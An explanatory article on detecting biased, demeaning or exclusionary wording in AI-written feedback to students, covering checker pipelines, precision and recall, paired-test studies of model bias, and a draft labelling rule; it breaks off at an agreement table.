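# Detecting biased or exclusionary language in AI-written feedback to students, and the accuracy of the filters

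## What a bias filter for student feedback does

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write feedback on students' writing in seconds, and schools and universities have begun to use them for this. But a model may give a student advice meant for someone with weak English because the student has a Spanish surname, or produce a remark that belittles a struggling writer. Some feedback systems therefore include a bias filter, which consists of an automatic check on each comment and a procedure for handling those that fail.

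The *generator* is the language model that writes the feedback. The *checker* examines that feedback before the student sees it. It may be a second language model, a classifier (a smaller program trained to sort text into categories), or a list of forbidden words. A *flag* marks a comment as breaking the checker's rule. The *filter* is the checker together with whatever the system does about its flags. A filter can work badly even when its checker is accurate, for instance if it deletes every flagged comment and leaves the student with nothing to work from.

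### From the essay to the screen

Suppose Lucía, who is fourteen, hands in an essay arguing that the school day should start later. The system sends her essay to the generator along with the assignment, the marking criteria and perhaps some facts about her, such as her name, year group or earlier marks. The instructions don't include her first language, but the generator returns this draft: "Your second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim. As English is not your first language, keep your sentences short."

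The draft comment goes to the checker before it goes to Lucía. The checker may take the draft alone or with the essay, and it returns a verdict, sometimes with a reason or a proposed rewording. If the checker doesn't flag the comment, the system releases it. If it does, the system can have the comment rewritten, which in this case should remove the second sentence and keep the first. The system can also hold the comment for a teacher to approve, edit or delete. If it drops the comment instead, Lucía never learns that her second paragraph needs evidence.

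Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models*, describe a working version of this sequence. They built it for short written reflections by 28 adult learners in an online course on AI. Five copies of the model GPT-4o, each with its own instructions, divide the work:

- An Evaluator scores the reflection and explains the scores.
- An Equity Monitor looks through that explanation for biased, exclusionary or culturally insensitive phrasing and proposes changes.
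- A third copy adds a question or two to make the learner think further.
- An Aggregator combines all this into a comment of at most 120 words.
- A last check returns either CONFIDENT or REVISE, and REVISE sends the comment back for one more rewrite.

Instructors are then supposed to review everything before release.

Three trained graders rated each finished comment as a whole, giving an average of 3.97 out of 5, with the highest marks for empathy and tone. Zhang and Luo don't report how often the Equity Monitor's objections were right or how much biased phrasing it missed, so the study shows that such a pipeline can run, but not how accurate its checker is. One published comment may show a side effect. A learner had written about the settings that control a language model's output, and the feedback recommended examples "across various cultures or industries". That advice may well have come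 from the Equity Monitor, although the paper does not trace it.

### Who uses AI-written feedback, and who reads it first

Many teachers use AI, but far fewer use it to comment on student work. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of American school educators used AI tools in the last school year. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which polled 545 American teachers in April and May, 62% had used AI for their work. Of those, 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers. British teachers gave similar answers in a YouGov survey of 1,033 teachers, reported in Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. In that survey, 80% used AI for work, and 8% of those users marked or graded with it.

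One source, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, reports a much higher figure. In polling of teachers in England from late 2025, 46% of those who had used AI for schoolwork used it for marking. This figure is hard to rely on because it is out of order in a list that otherwise runs from the highest percentage to the lowest, and because Wespieser concludes that most use is outside marking.

Teacher surveys probably understate how many students see AI comments, because a single decision by a ministry or school district can bring a tool into many classrooms. Singapore's Education Ministry has a tool, Markly, that helps teachers give detailed feedback on geography essays, with other subjects to follow (Tushara, 2026, *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*). American school districts are piloting commercial products such as Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo (Tan, Phalen and Demszky,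 2026, *Marked Pedagogies*).

AI grading appeals to universities because marking involves so much reading and writing. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives the example of a class of 50 students who each write a 1,500-word essay and receive 200 words of feedback. The lecturer has to read or write 85,000 words for that one assignment. Makers of learning platforms advertise AI grading as a built-in feature.

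Students can also get comments with no teacher involved. German start-ups such as FelloFish and Edaira offer feedback tools to pupils as well as teachers, according to *Lerne schreiben wie ein Chatbot* (Menhard, 2026), an interview with a researcher who considers the tools unsuitable for schools. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 37% of 1,054 British undergraduates used AI to enhance or edit their writing. Not all of that use is feedback, but a student who pastes a draft into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with it is getting AI-written feedback, and the only filter is whatever the chatbot's maker has installed.

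Where a teacher reviews AI feedback before the student receives it, it is unclear how closely the teacher reads it. The Ipsos questionnaire did not cover this. The best evidence comes from a British trial run with Jisc, a body that supports universities and colleges on digital technology. Participating institutions had to keep a human overseeing the process wherever AI marked or commented on student work. They found this "more complex than one might initially think", and it may save academics no time in the long run, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026). Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* also says that human involvement can be hard to maintain in practice, and mentions parallel marking as one way to secure it. A lecturer who checks every comment against every essay loses much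 of the time that the tool was supposed to save. Moule (2026), in *The practicalities of keeping the human in the loop*, expects this tension between meaningful human involvement and saving time to remain central as the pilot continues.

Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, report that 58% of American public school teachers get no formal or informal guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, so a good deal depends on the individual teacher. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing*, interviewed Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach. Sacurom avoids giving it context about particular students, and instead supplies her marking criteria and a goal for the task, such as getting from three sentences to five. She takes this precaution before any filter checks the feedback. Filter developers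 should assume that some users will be this careful and that others will send the AI's feedback without such precautions.

### Three kinds of wording, and one that only sounds harsh

The filters in question look for three kinds of wording, which overlap.

**Biased wording** assumes something about a student because of a group the student belongs to or seems to belong to. The second sentence of Lucía's feedback is an example: "As English is not your first language, keep your sentences short." This is biased even if the guess about her first language is correct, because the advice is based on that guess rather than on any sentence she wrote. If her sentences are too long, the feedback can point to one that is.

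**Demeaning wording** belittles the student instead of judging the work. An example is "Only someone who can't be bothered would hand this in," which contains no information about the essay. The sentence mentions no group and would be equally bad for any student.

**Exclusionary wording** treats some students as outsiders, or takes one group's background as the norm. The "we" in "Open with a memory we all share, like unwrapping presents on Christmas morning" excludes pupils whose families do not celebrate Christmas, even though the advice is friendly and quite specific.

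The first sentence of Lucía's feedback, "Your second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim," is blunt. But it identifies a fault in a specific paragraph, and it would be equally true of the same paragraph from any other student. A teacher might prefer a gentler version for a nervous fourteen-year-old, but a bias filter should not flag the sentence because that is a question of tone.

### Counting the errors

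A checker can fail in two ways. A *false positive* is an acceptable comment that the checker flags, such as the remark about missing evidence. The student may then lose a useful criticism, or a teacher may spend time on a comment that was fine. A *false negative* is a biased comment that the checker passes, so the student reads it.

To measure either error, people have to read a set of comments and decide which ones break the rule. The table gives invented results for 100 comments, 10 of which the readers judged to be violations.

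| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags it** | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| **Checker passes it** | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged comments that break the rule. The checker raised 15 flags and 6 were correct, so precision is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40.

*Recall* is the share of rule-breaking comments that the checker flags. It flagged 6 of the 10 rule-breaking comments, so recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60.

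The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable comments that the checker flags, here 9 ÷ 90 = 0.10. It is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flags that are correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this checker flags only one acceptable comment in ten, even though a teacher reviewing its 15 flags would find that 9 were mistaken.

*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

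F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a checker needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. A checker that flagged all 100 comments would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. F1 doesn't show whether a checker's errors are mostly false alarms or missed comments. A checker with precision 0.60 and recall 0.40 also has an F1 of 0.48, but it would raise fewer false alarms than the one in the table and miss more biased comments. Someone choosing between the two needs to see precision and recall separately.

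*Accuracy*, the figure that non-specialists most often ask for, is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The checker was right about 6 violations and 81 acceptable comments out of 100 comments, so its accuracy is 87%. A checker that never flags anything would be wrong about the 10 violations and right about the other 90 comments, so it would score higher, at 90%, despite catching no violations. Its accuracy would rise further as violations became rarer, reaching 99% if one comment in 100 broke the rule. (Precision also tends to fall when violations are rare, for a separate reason.) An accuracy figure therefore means little without the *base rate*, the share of all comments that break the rule before any filtering.

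### Why tone is a poor guide

The main difficulty is that harsh wording is not the same as biased wording and is much easier to detect. A checker that reacts to negative language will flag "gives no evidence", "unclear" and "does not answer the question", which are criticisms a student needs to improve. It will pass a kind comment that reflects low expectations. Tan and colleagues had four older language models comment on the same essays under different descriptions of the writer. They quote a comment for a student with a learning disability that begins "Great start to your argument!" and then recommends splitting a sentence into shorter ones. No word in it is offensive, and for some essays it would be good advice, but without that description the models wrote more about reasoning and analysis. Tan and colleagues identify two parts of this pattern. Positive feedback bias is more praise for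 some groups than for others for the same work, and feedback withholding is less substantive criticism for the same work. Learning Commons, which makes automatic evaluators for AI feedback, warns developers of a related failure, feedback that is "warm but generic". A checker that sees one comment at a time, without the essay or the comments other students received, has almost no evidence of any of these problems. Making it stricter about tone will remove more honest criticism without correcting the low expectations.

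## What the filter has to catch: how bias appears in AI-written feedback

Most of the evidence on bias in AI-written feedback comes from the *paired test*. Researchers ask a generator to comment on the same piece of work twice, changing only what the prompt says about the student, and compare the comments. If the comments differ consistently across many pieces of work, the description of the student must be the cause. Psychologists ran this kind of test on people long before language models existed, and the terms "positive feedback bias" and "feedback withholding" come from their work.

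### Praise and criticism from human markers

Harber (1998), in *Feedback to Minorities*, had White undergraduates comment on essays and led them to believe that the writer was either a Black or a White fellow student. They criticised the content less when they thought the writer was Black, but their comments on mechanics showed no such leniency. Criticising an argument takes more judgement than correcting a spelling mistake, and a marker may worry about how that judgement looks. Harber suspected a social motive of this sort rather than an automatic reaction.

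In *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*, Harber, Gorman and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with schoolteachers instead of undergraduates. According to Rutgers University's *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, 113 White teachers from two districts in the New York area took part, and all believed that a real student would read their comments. The researchers had written a deliberately poor essay for the study. Teachers gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the writer was Latino. When they thought the writer was Black, they did so only if they had little support from colleagues and administrators at their school. In a later review, *The model of threat-infused intergroup feedback*, Harber (2023) calls the bias reliable and says that it affects feedback to several ethnic groups in North America and Europe.

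Harber's early experiments combined praise and criticism into a single score, so they did not settle whether markers add praise or hold back criticism. Croft (2011), in *The Feedback Withholding Bias*, separated the two. Students at the University of British Columbia thought they were advising high-school pupils through a mentoring scheme. They highlighted good writing in yellow and writing that needed work in blue, and Croft measured the highlighting in centimetres. In an experiment with 62 White and Asian participants, essays by a supposedly Black author received about a quarter less criticism than essays by a White author (an average of 34.98 cm of blue, compared with 46.53 cm), while the amount of yellow did not differ significantly.

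An earlier experiment of Croft's, with 52 White participants and a supposedly Aboriginal author, showed no overall difference. In both experiments, the people who withheld most were those who wanted to avoid looking prejudiced but reported little personal commitment to being unprejudiced. *The feedback withholding bias* (Croft and Schmader, 2012) centres on this result. The human effect is therefore real but depends a good deal on who is marking.

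The human study closest to the AI findings is *The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2019), which examined the wording of long comments that White undergraduates wrote on a poor essay. A supposedly Black writer got more open praise, but in simpler and less analytic language, with more personal pronouns and more positive emotion words. Reeves and her colleagues describe this as explicit praise delivered in an implicitly diminishing manner.

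### Twelve descriptions of the same writer

Tan and colleagues ran the paired test on AI feedback to 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and the other half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. Four models commented on each essay: GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B from Meta.

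In the basic prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments attached to particular passages. For the other runs, they added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." The basic prompt and the 12 versions with a description produced 13 sets of comments per essay from each model, or 31,200 sets in all.

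They then picked out the words that were unusually common under one description, using a statistic that compares word frequencies in two bodies of text. They compared feedback to Black, Hispanic and Asian students with feedback to White students, and did the same for girls and boys, unmotivated and motivated students, and low and high achievers. For English learners and students with a learning disability, they used feedback from the basic prompt as the comparison. They treated the 20 most distinctive words as each description's signature.

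The table gives a few words from each list. The last two columns show the share of the feedback made up of the 20 signature words when the prompt contained no description, and how many percentage points the description added to that share. The shares leave out very common words such as "the" and words that belong to the essay topic.

| Description of the student | Words that became more common | Words that became less common | Share with no description | Points added |
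|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | should, spelling, unclear, proofread | consider, potential, compelling, nuanced | 10.61% | 2.37 |
| English learner | vocabulary, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument | 4.91% | 3.83 |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument, specific | 3.26% | 3.33 |
| Black | great, powerful, our, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.04% | 1.87 |
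| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, polished | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument | 1.71% | 2.01 |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, mindful | evidence, claim, counterargument, vague | 2.45% | 1.44 |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful, we | explain, example, data, detail | 6.08% | 0.58 |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced, academic | 5.80% | 4.26 |

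The word "evidence" appeared less often in feedback to English learners and to Black, Hispanic and Asian students, although the essays were the same. English learners instead got comments on spelling and verb tenses, as did Hispanic students to a lesser extent, although the prompt gave no information about their English. Black students got warm remarks about personal experience and its connection to history or society, and fewer corrections of any kind, including grammar. This differs from the feedback given by Harber's undergraduates, who went easier on content but not on mechanics. A filter designed around the human pattern would check for the wrong thing in feedback to some groups.

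Describing a student as Black nearly tripled the share of signature words (those typical of feedback to Black students), from 1.04% to about 2.9%. Describing a student as female had the smallest effect, but the share of signature words for female students was already fairly high. Calling a student high-achieving lowered the share of words typical of feedback to low-achieving students by 4.25 points, as expected. But calling a student White raised the share of words typical of feedback to Black students by 0.35 points, so any mention of race seems to bring in some talk of identity. Calling a student motivated also raised the share of words typical of feedback to unmotivated students, by 0.96 points.

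The researchers chose the 20 words because they were common in feedback to a given group, and then counted them in that same feedback, so some increase was bound to appear. The percentages are useful for judging how strong a pattern is, but they are not a second confirmation that it exists. The words "evidence" and "claim" also became rarer in feedback to some students. This is good reason to think that those students received less criticism of their arguments, but the researchers did not count the criticisms themselves, the way Croft measured the blue ink.

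Tan and colleagues name other limits of their study. They used two assignments from one essay collection, tested each attribute separately although real students have several at once, and drew on American stereotypes. The signature words for race and gender also depended heavily on the assignment. For those two attributes, only 24 to 38% of the top words were the same for the community service letters and the Mars essays, compared with 63 to 72% for achievement, language, disability and motivation. Many of the words that differed were near-synonyms, but a list of suspicious words built from one assignment would still miss a lot on another.

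Some of these differences may not be bias. An English learner may well want more help with verb tenses, and a teacher who knows that a student is discouraged may be right to begin with praise. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts this but argues that a teacher decides based on knowledge of the individual, whereas the models shifted their feedback for every student with the same label. That argument is strongest for race and gender, which give no information about what an essay needs. It is weaker for learning disabilities because the label may give some information, though it covers so many conditions that it can hardly justify shorter sentences for everyone.

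### Newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and a school that buys a feedback tool today will probably get a newer model. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) tested six models for gender bias, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. It used 600 student essays from another public collection. For each essay, the prompt introduced the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school.

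They compared the feedback by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the distance between the feedback for John and the feedback for Emily on the same essay, and tested whether it was larger than chance would produce. They expressed the result as Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size on which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

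Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no effect. The effect size (d) was 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama-3-8B. On this evidence, OpenAI's newer small model still reacts to a student's gender, but much less than its predecessor. The prompt changed the name, the pronoun and the type of school together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect.

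A distance shows that two texts differ but not how, so Du and colleagues read samples of the feedback and counted certain features in the output of GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B. Emily tended to get instructions, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences" and "Focus on the errors I mentioned". John more often got options, such as "You could have used". Psychologists call offering options autonomy-supporting because it leaves the decision with the learner. The researchers worry that girls who mostly receive instructions will come to see themselves as people who follow directions.

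The counts are less striking than the examples. GPT-4o mini's score for autonomy-supporting wording was 28.0 for John and 27.1 for Emily. Alex, the neutral student, scored lowest at 25.5, which does not fit a simple pattern of deferring to boys and controlling girls. The researchers also took their samples from the feedback that differed most clearly by gender, so an ordinary pair of comments would probably differ less. The contrast between directive and autonomy-supporting wording is worth testing for, but this study is weak evidence for basing a rule on it.

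Gender may not be the most important cue. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tutors, including GPT-5 mini, on school questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The tutors talked with a student simulated by another language model, rather than giving feedback on essays. The tutor's prompt explicitly gave the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. An *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses text against written criteria, then rated each of the tutor's turns on five points, such as whether it identified the student's mistake and whether it offered a concrete next step. To check the judge, three researchers labelled 180 turns, and its agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the point.

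First language and immigration produced the largest gaps. Gaps range from 0, where there is no consistent difference between two groups, to 1, where every difference favours the same group. At 0.2, about 60% of the differences favour one group and 40% favour the other. In physics, the gap between native and non-native speakers of English averaged 0.21 for GPT-5 mini and 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Gaps for gender and income were generally smaller. These averages ignore direction, so they show that the tutors treated the groups differently but not which group was better off.

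Better tutors were not fairer. LLaMA-3.1-8B, the weakest of the five, exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.10 in only one of 12 combinations of subject and student attribute, the fewest of any tutor. Special training for tutoring narrowed some gaps and widened others. In physics, it cut one model's gap in the tone of corrections from 0.29 to 0.16, but in mathematics it doubled the gap between native and non-native speakers from 0.07 to 0.14.

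Outside education, *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-5.1 and other models asked to adapt to a person's demographic profile. Most of them treated the person as a typical member of the group. GPT-5.1's answers for two age groups differed more as the age gap increased, as one would expect if the model relied on a stereotype of each group. These findings don't come from student feedback, but a pupil's profile is the same kind of input.

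The newest models in the two educational studies date from 2025, and the results vary so much between models that a good result for one is weak evidence about another. Anyone building a filter therefore needs to run a paired test on the model whose feedback the filter will check, and repeat it when the supplier changes that model.

### Cues that nobody typed in

Keeping descriptions of students out of the prompt should help a lot. Tan and colleagues found that a description often had ten times as large an effect as any real characteristic of the student or the essay. But descriptions can get in without a teacher typing them, for instance when a feedback tool is connected to a school's records, and a model can pick up cues from other places.

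A student's name alone can bias the feedback. When Tan and colleagues replaced explicit descriptions of students with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, feedback for typically Black names used more of the words associated with feedback to Black students. Feedback for names that were not White or not male used slightly more of the words associated with learning disability and low motivation. These effects were smaller and much less consistent than those of explicit descriptions. Zhao and colleagues found larger name effects in tutoring. Explicit statements had barely affected LLaMA-3.1-8B's output, but changing only the student's name produced a gap of 0.21 when the two names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Names affected GPT-5 mini's output less than statements did. A generator that passes a test with explicit descriptions may therefore still fail one with names, so a careful tester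 would run both.

Gender cues in the essay itself are harder to remove. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues left the writer out of the prompt and swapped gendered words inside the essays, using a list of 192 pairs. An essay about a boy who longs to join the Seagoing Cowboys became one about a girl and the Seagoing Cowgirls. When they replaced male words with female ones in 300 essays, the feedback of all six models shifted, with a d between 0.26 and 0.29. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models, whose feedback had not shifted in response to the names John and Emily. When they replaced female words with male ones in another 300 essays, they found no reliable shift. When they ran unaltered essays a second time, the feedback changed hardly more than expected by chance.

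The researchers conclude that models have guardrails against explicit mentions of gender but not against subtle ones. That may be right, but the experiment allows other explanations. The altered words mostly describe people in the essay, such as a friend or a mother, and the student who wrote it could be of either gender. The two sets of 300 also contained different essays, so the lopsided result may be due to subject matter as much as to the direction of the swap. The experiment does show that small changes of wording unrelated to an essay's quality can alter the feedback.

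A student's dialect could have the same effect, and a school cannot remove it from an essay before asking for feedback. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment with 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in four varieties of English, including African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten openly available models judged the unseen writers as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates, and associated different dialects with different stereotypes. The experiment was about housing, so it is an open question whether the same associations affect comments on schoolwork.

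### What one comment can show

These findings differ in how much text a checker needs to detect them, and a few are visible in a single comment. GPT-3.5, told that the student was female, recommended explaining how community service can benefit "girls like us", which assigns the student to a group and implies that the software belongs to it too. The same model referred to "young Black leaders" in feedback to a student described as Black, and wrote to one described as Hispanic that "your perspective and cultural background" might affect how the student viewed a landform on Mars. GPT-4o advised a student described as Asian to capitalise the word "I" "to show self-respect". A good checker should flag each of these comments, as a competent reader would.

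Even here, the essay can matter. If a student has written about what volunteering did for her as a young Black woman, a comment that takes up that point is responding to her work, but a checker given only the comment could not tell. Over-praise, meaning praise that the work does not support, also cannot be judged without the essay. "Your personal story is powerful!" may be accurate, or it may be unsupported because the only personal story in the essay is one flat sentence about picking up litter.

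Other remarks seem unbiased even when read alongside the essay. For a student described as Hispanic, GPT-4o suggested adding "family responsibilities" as an example of the important things that community service might crowd out. The example suits the argument, and many 13-year-olds have family responsibilities. But words like "family" came up more often for Hispanic students than for White students. This is *bias across comments*, a difference in how groups of students are addressed, which appears only when someone compares many comments.

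Most of what Tan and colleagues measured is of this kind. Suppose a comment has 20 words left after very common words and topic words are removed. On average, it would contain 0.2 words typical of feedback to Black students without the description and 0.6 with it. Many comments in both conditions would contain none of these words, and many of the rest would contain a single ordinary one such as "great" or "our". Withheld criticism is even harder to detect because there is no sentence to flag. A checker can assess the remark about commas, but it can't detect that another student would have received a remark about evidence instead.

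Human review has the same limitation. Mei Tan recommends that teachers read AI feedback before passing it on, but according to The Hechinger Report, which interviewed her, the differences are hard to notice in any single piece of feedback, though clear across hundreds. A teacher who approves 30 comments in an evening could catch the phrase "girls like us" but is much less likely to notice that her English learners got fewer questions about their reasoning, particularly since their essays differ too.

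### Two acceptable comments on one essay

Here is an invented pair. The paragraph of Lucía's essay that lacks evidence claims that a later start would improve pupils' concentration. It also contains a long sentence with a misplaced apostrophe. The generator comments on the paragraph twice. The first time, the prompt says nothing about the writer:

> You make an interesting claim about concentration. Consider adding a study or an example from your own school to support it. How would you answer a parent who has to leave for work at seven?

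The second time, the prompt adds that the student is an English learner:

> Great start! Remember that "its" has no apostrophe here. Try splitting your long sentence into two shorter ones so your reader can follow your idea more easily.

A filter for biased, demeaning or exclusionary wording should pass both comments. The second is polite, specific and correct about the apostrophe, and it doesn't mention Lucía's background. A teacher might write the same thing to any student with a stray apostrophe and a long sentence.

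The description made Lucía's feedback less useful. The second comment doesn't mention the missing evidence, which was the main weakness of her paragraph. If she follows the advice, she will hand in a tidier paragraph that still lacks evidence. She also loses the question about the parent, the only part of either comment that would make her think about the other side of the argument. She can't find this out, because she receives only one of the two comments.

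A single pair like this could be an accident. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs of an identical prompt can also produce one comment about evidence and another about apostrophes. It takes many essays to tell a consistent pattern from chance. Tan and colleagues checked how many they needed. With 300 essays per description, about 90% of the top 20 words were statistically reliable, and with 600 all of them were. One class doesn't write that many essays on one assignment, so a teacher working alone could hardly gather the evidence, but the company or school district that runs the tool could.

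## Writing the rule: what counts as a violation

"No biased language" is too vague for a checker to apply consistently. One reader would apply it to "Your second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim" because the sentence sounds unkind, while another would apply it only to slurs. A usable rule is specific enough that two people reading the same comment separately will usually reach the same verdict. It should also cover only what a reader can see in one comment and the essay it responds to, because no wording would let a checker detect bias that appears only when comments are compared.

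### Four questions about a comment

A comment can address the student as "you" and still judge only the work. "You give no evidence" is about the paragraph, while "You are not a logical thinker" is about the student. "You rushed this" falls between the two, since a reader can tell from the paragraph that a step is missing but not how long the student spent on it. The rule has to settle such cases in advance. A reasonable choice is to allow "You rushed this", which describes one occasion, and to forbid "You are lazy", which describes the student's character.

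A comment can also assume something about a student based on a group the student belongs to. A rule against such assumptions covers both biased and exclusionary wording. If Lucía writes in her essay that she speaks Spanish at home, a comment can mention her Spanish without assuming anything, but advising her to write short sentences because she speaks Spanish does make an assumption about her.

A comment's harshness shouldn't decide whether it counts as a violation. Harshness is still worth recording separately, because annotators (the people who label the comments) who dislike a blunt remark can then mark it as harsh and are less tempted to call it demeaning.

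People will probably disagree more on the remaining question, whether the praise fits the work. *Exposía* (2026), a collection of university students' project proposals and peer reviews with human scores, offers some indirect evidence. The human scorers agreed more on aspects that needed little subject knowledge than on content. Language models also matched the human scores well on those aspects and less well on content. Over-praise is a fault in feedback, but any student can receive it, so under a bias rule it should be recorded separately.

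Put together, the rule might read:

A comment breaks the rule if it belittles the student as a person, assumes something about the student because of a group they belong to or seem to belong to, or treats one group's background as everyone's. Repeating a fact the student gives in the essay is not an assumption, but guessing at the student's ability from that fact is. Bluntness and criticism of the work do not break the rule. Anyone applying the rule should quote the words that break it, and note harsh wording and unsupported praise separately.

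Two parts of this rule follow earlier work on labelling similar material. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) looked for prejudice against disabled people in AI-written conversations between hiring managers. Its annotators had to quote the offending passage and justify the label, which makes it harder to condemn a text on a general impression. *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), a dataset of condescending passages about vulnerable groups in the news, defines both what counts as condescension and what does not. For example, a stark description of a desperate situation is not condescending merely because it saddens the reader. Similarly, feedback to a student is not a violation merely because it is blunt.

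### Eight comments on Lucía's essay

The table shows how the rule applies to eight invented comments. Lucía states her position clearly at the start of her essay, gives no evidence that a later school day would improve concentration, and doesn't mention her family.

| Comment | Belittles the student? | Assumes something from a group? | Harsh? | Does the praise fit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
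| "This paragraph fails. You claim that pupils would concentrate better and offer no evidence whatsoever." | No | No | Yes | No praise | Acceptable |
| "Don't worry about evidence. Just filling a page is a real achievement for you!" | Yes | No | No | No | Demeaning |
| "Did you think at all before you wrote this?" | Yes | No | Yes | No praise | Demeaning |
| "Girls often find arguing uncomfortable, so try a gentler opening." | No | Yes | No | No praise | Biased |
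| "Begin with a scene every family knows, like Mum driving you to school." | No | Yes | No | No praise | Exclusionary |
| "This is flawless. I have never read a stronger argument." | No | No | No | No | Acceptable, with a note on over-praise |
| "Your opening states your position clearly. Now add a study to support your claim about concentration." | No | No | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| "Could your family's traditions give you an example here?" | No | Disputed | No | No praise | Disputed |

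Lucía can learn what to fix from the harsh comment about missing evidence, but the cheerful one about filling a page excuses her from fixing it because she supposedly can't be expected to.

Annotators could reasonably disagree about the comment on family traditions. One might say that any pupil writing about mornings could draw on life at home, while another might suspect that the generator mentioned traditions because of the name Lucía and would not have done so for a pupil named Emily. They can't tell which is right from the comment alone, although a paired test might help. Forcing them to agree would hide the uncertainty, so it is better to keep both labels and mark the comment as disputed.

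### The Learning Commons tone evaluator

Learning Commons has published a ready-made rule that covers some of the same ground, together with an LLM judge that applies it. Learning Commons' *Tone Appropriateness* describes the evaluator, which came out on July 29, 2026. It needs two inputs, the student's text and the feedback on it, and it answers yes or no on three features:

- The language is neutral and professional.
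- The feedback addresses the work and does not judge the student.
- Any praise is in proportion to the quality of the work.

The evaluator also returns a single score of 1 or 0, the reasons for it and a suggested adjustment.

A score of 0 can mean that the feedback is harsh, judges the student, or inflates its praise. "This paragraph fails" and "This is flawless" could therefore both score 0, although they need opposite corrections. A developer who blocked every 0 might remove blunt but useful criticism without noticing, because the count of zeros doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

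The three features are more informative than the score, but they overlap. In Learning Commons' example, the feedback calls an incomplete answer "absolutely perfect". It fails on praise, and it also fails on neutral language because the wording is effusive. A comment that fails on neutral language is therefore not always harsh, and a developer has to read the justification to see why it failed.

None of the features concerns assumptions about groups. The comment "As English is not your first language, keep your sentences short" could well score 1, because it is calm, contains no praise and gives advice about sentences. The evaluator checks tone, so a bias filter would need a further question about those assumptions.

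The documentation leaves the evaluator's accuracy unclear. Learning Commons' *Accuracy* defines accuracy as the percentage of verdicts that exactly match experts' labels, with one run per input, but the page on tone doesn't give that percentage. According to that page, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on test examples kept apart from development, but Learning Commons chose GPT-5.4 so that all its evaluators would be consistent. The evaluator runs at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the output, so the same comment may pass once and fail the next time. Learning Commons recommends running an evaluator several times and taking the majority result. Changing the model can also change the verdict, according to Learning Commons' *Release notes*.

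The evaluator supports American grades 8–9, roughly ages 13 to 15. Learning Commons' *Introduction* to the family of feedback evaluators gives a wider range, grades 6–12, but says they were validated only on short exercises from the writing platform Quill.org, in which students complete a claim with "because" and some evidence. Lucía is the right age, but she wrote a full essay, which the validation did not cover.

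Learning Commons also warns that what reads as supportive or harsh may vary across communities, and that the labels come from a small set of annotators. A school could check for such variation by having readers from several communities rate the same comments. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) used a similar design for online comments about disability, with 130 disabled raters in the United States and 45 in India.

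### Measuring agreement

To find out whether a rule is clear, two people label the same comments without consulting each other. Suppose two teachers apply the rule to 100 comments:

| | Teacher B: violation | Teacher B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher A: violation** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Teacher A: acceptable** | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

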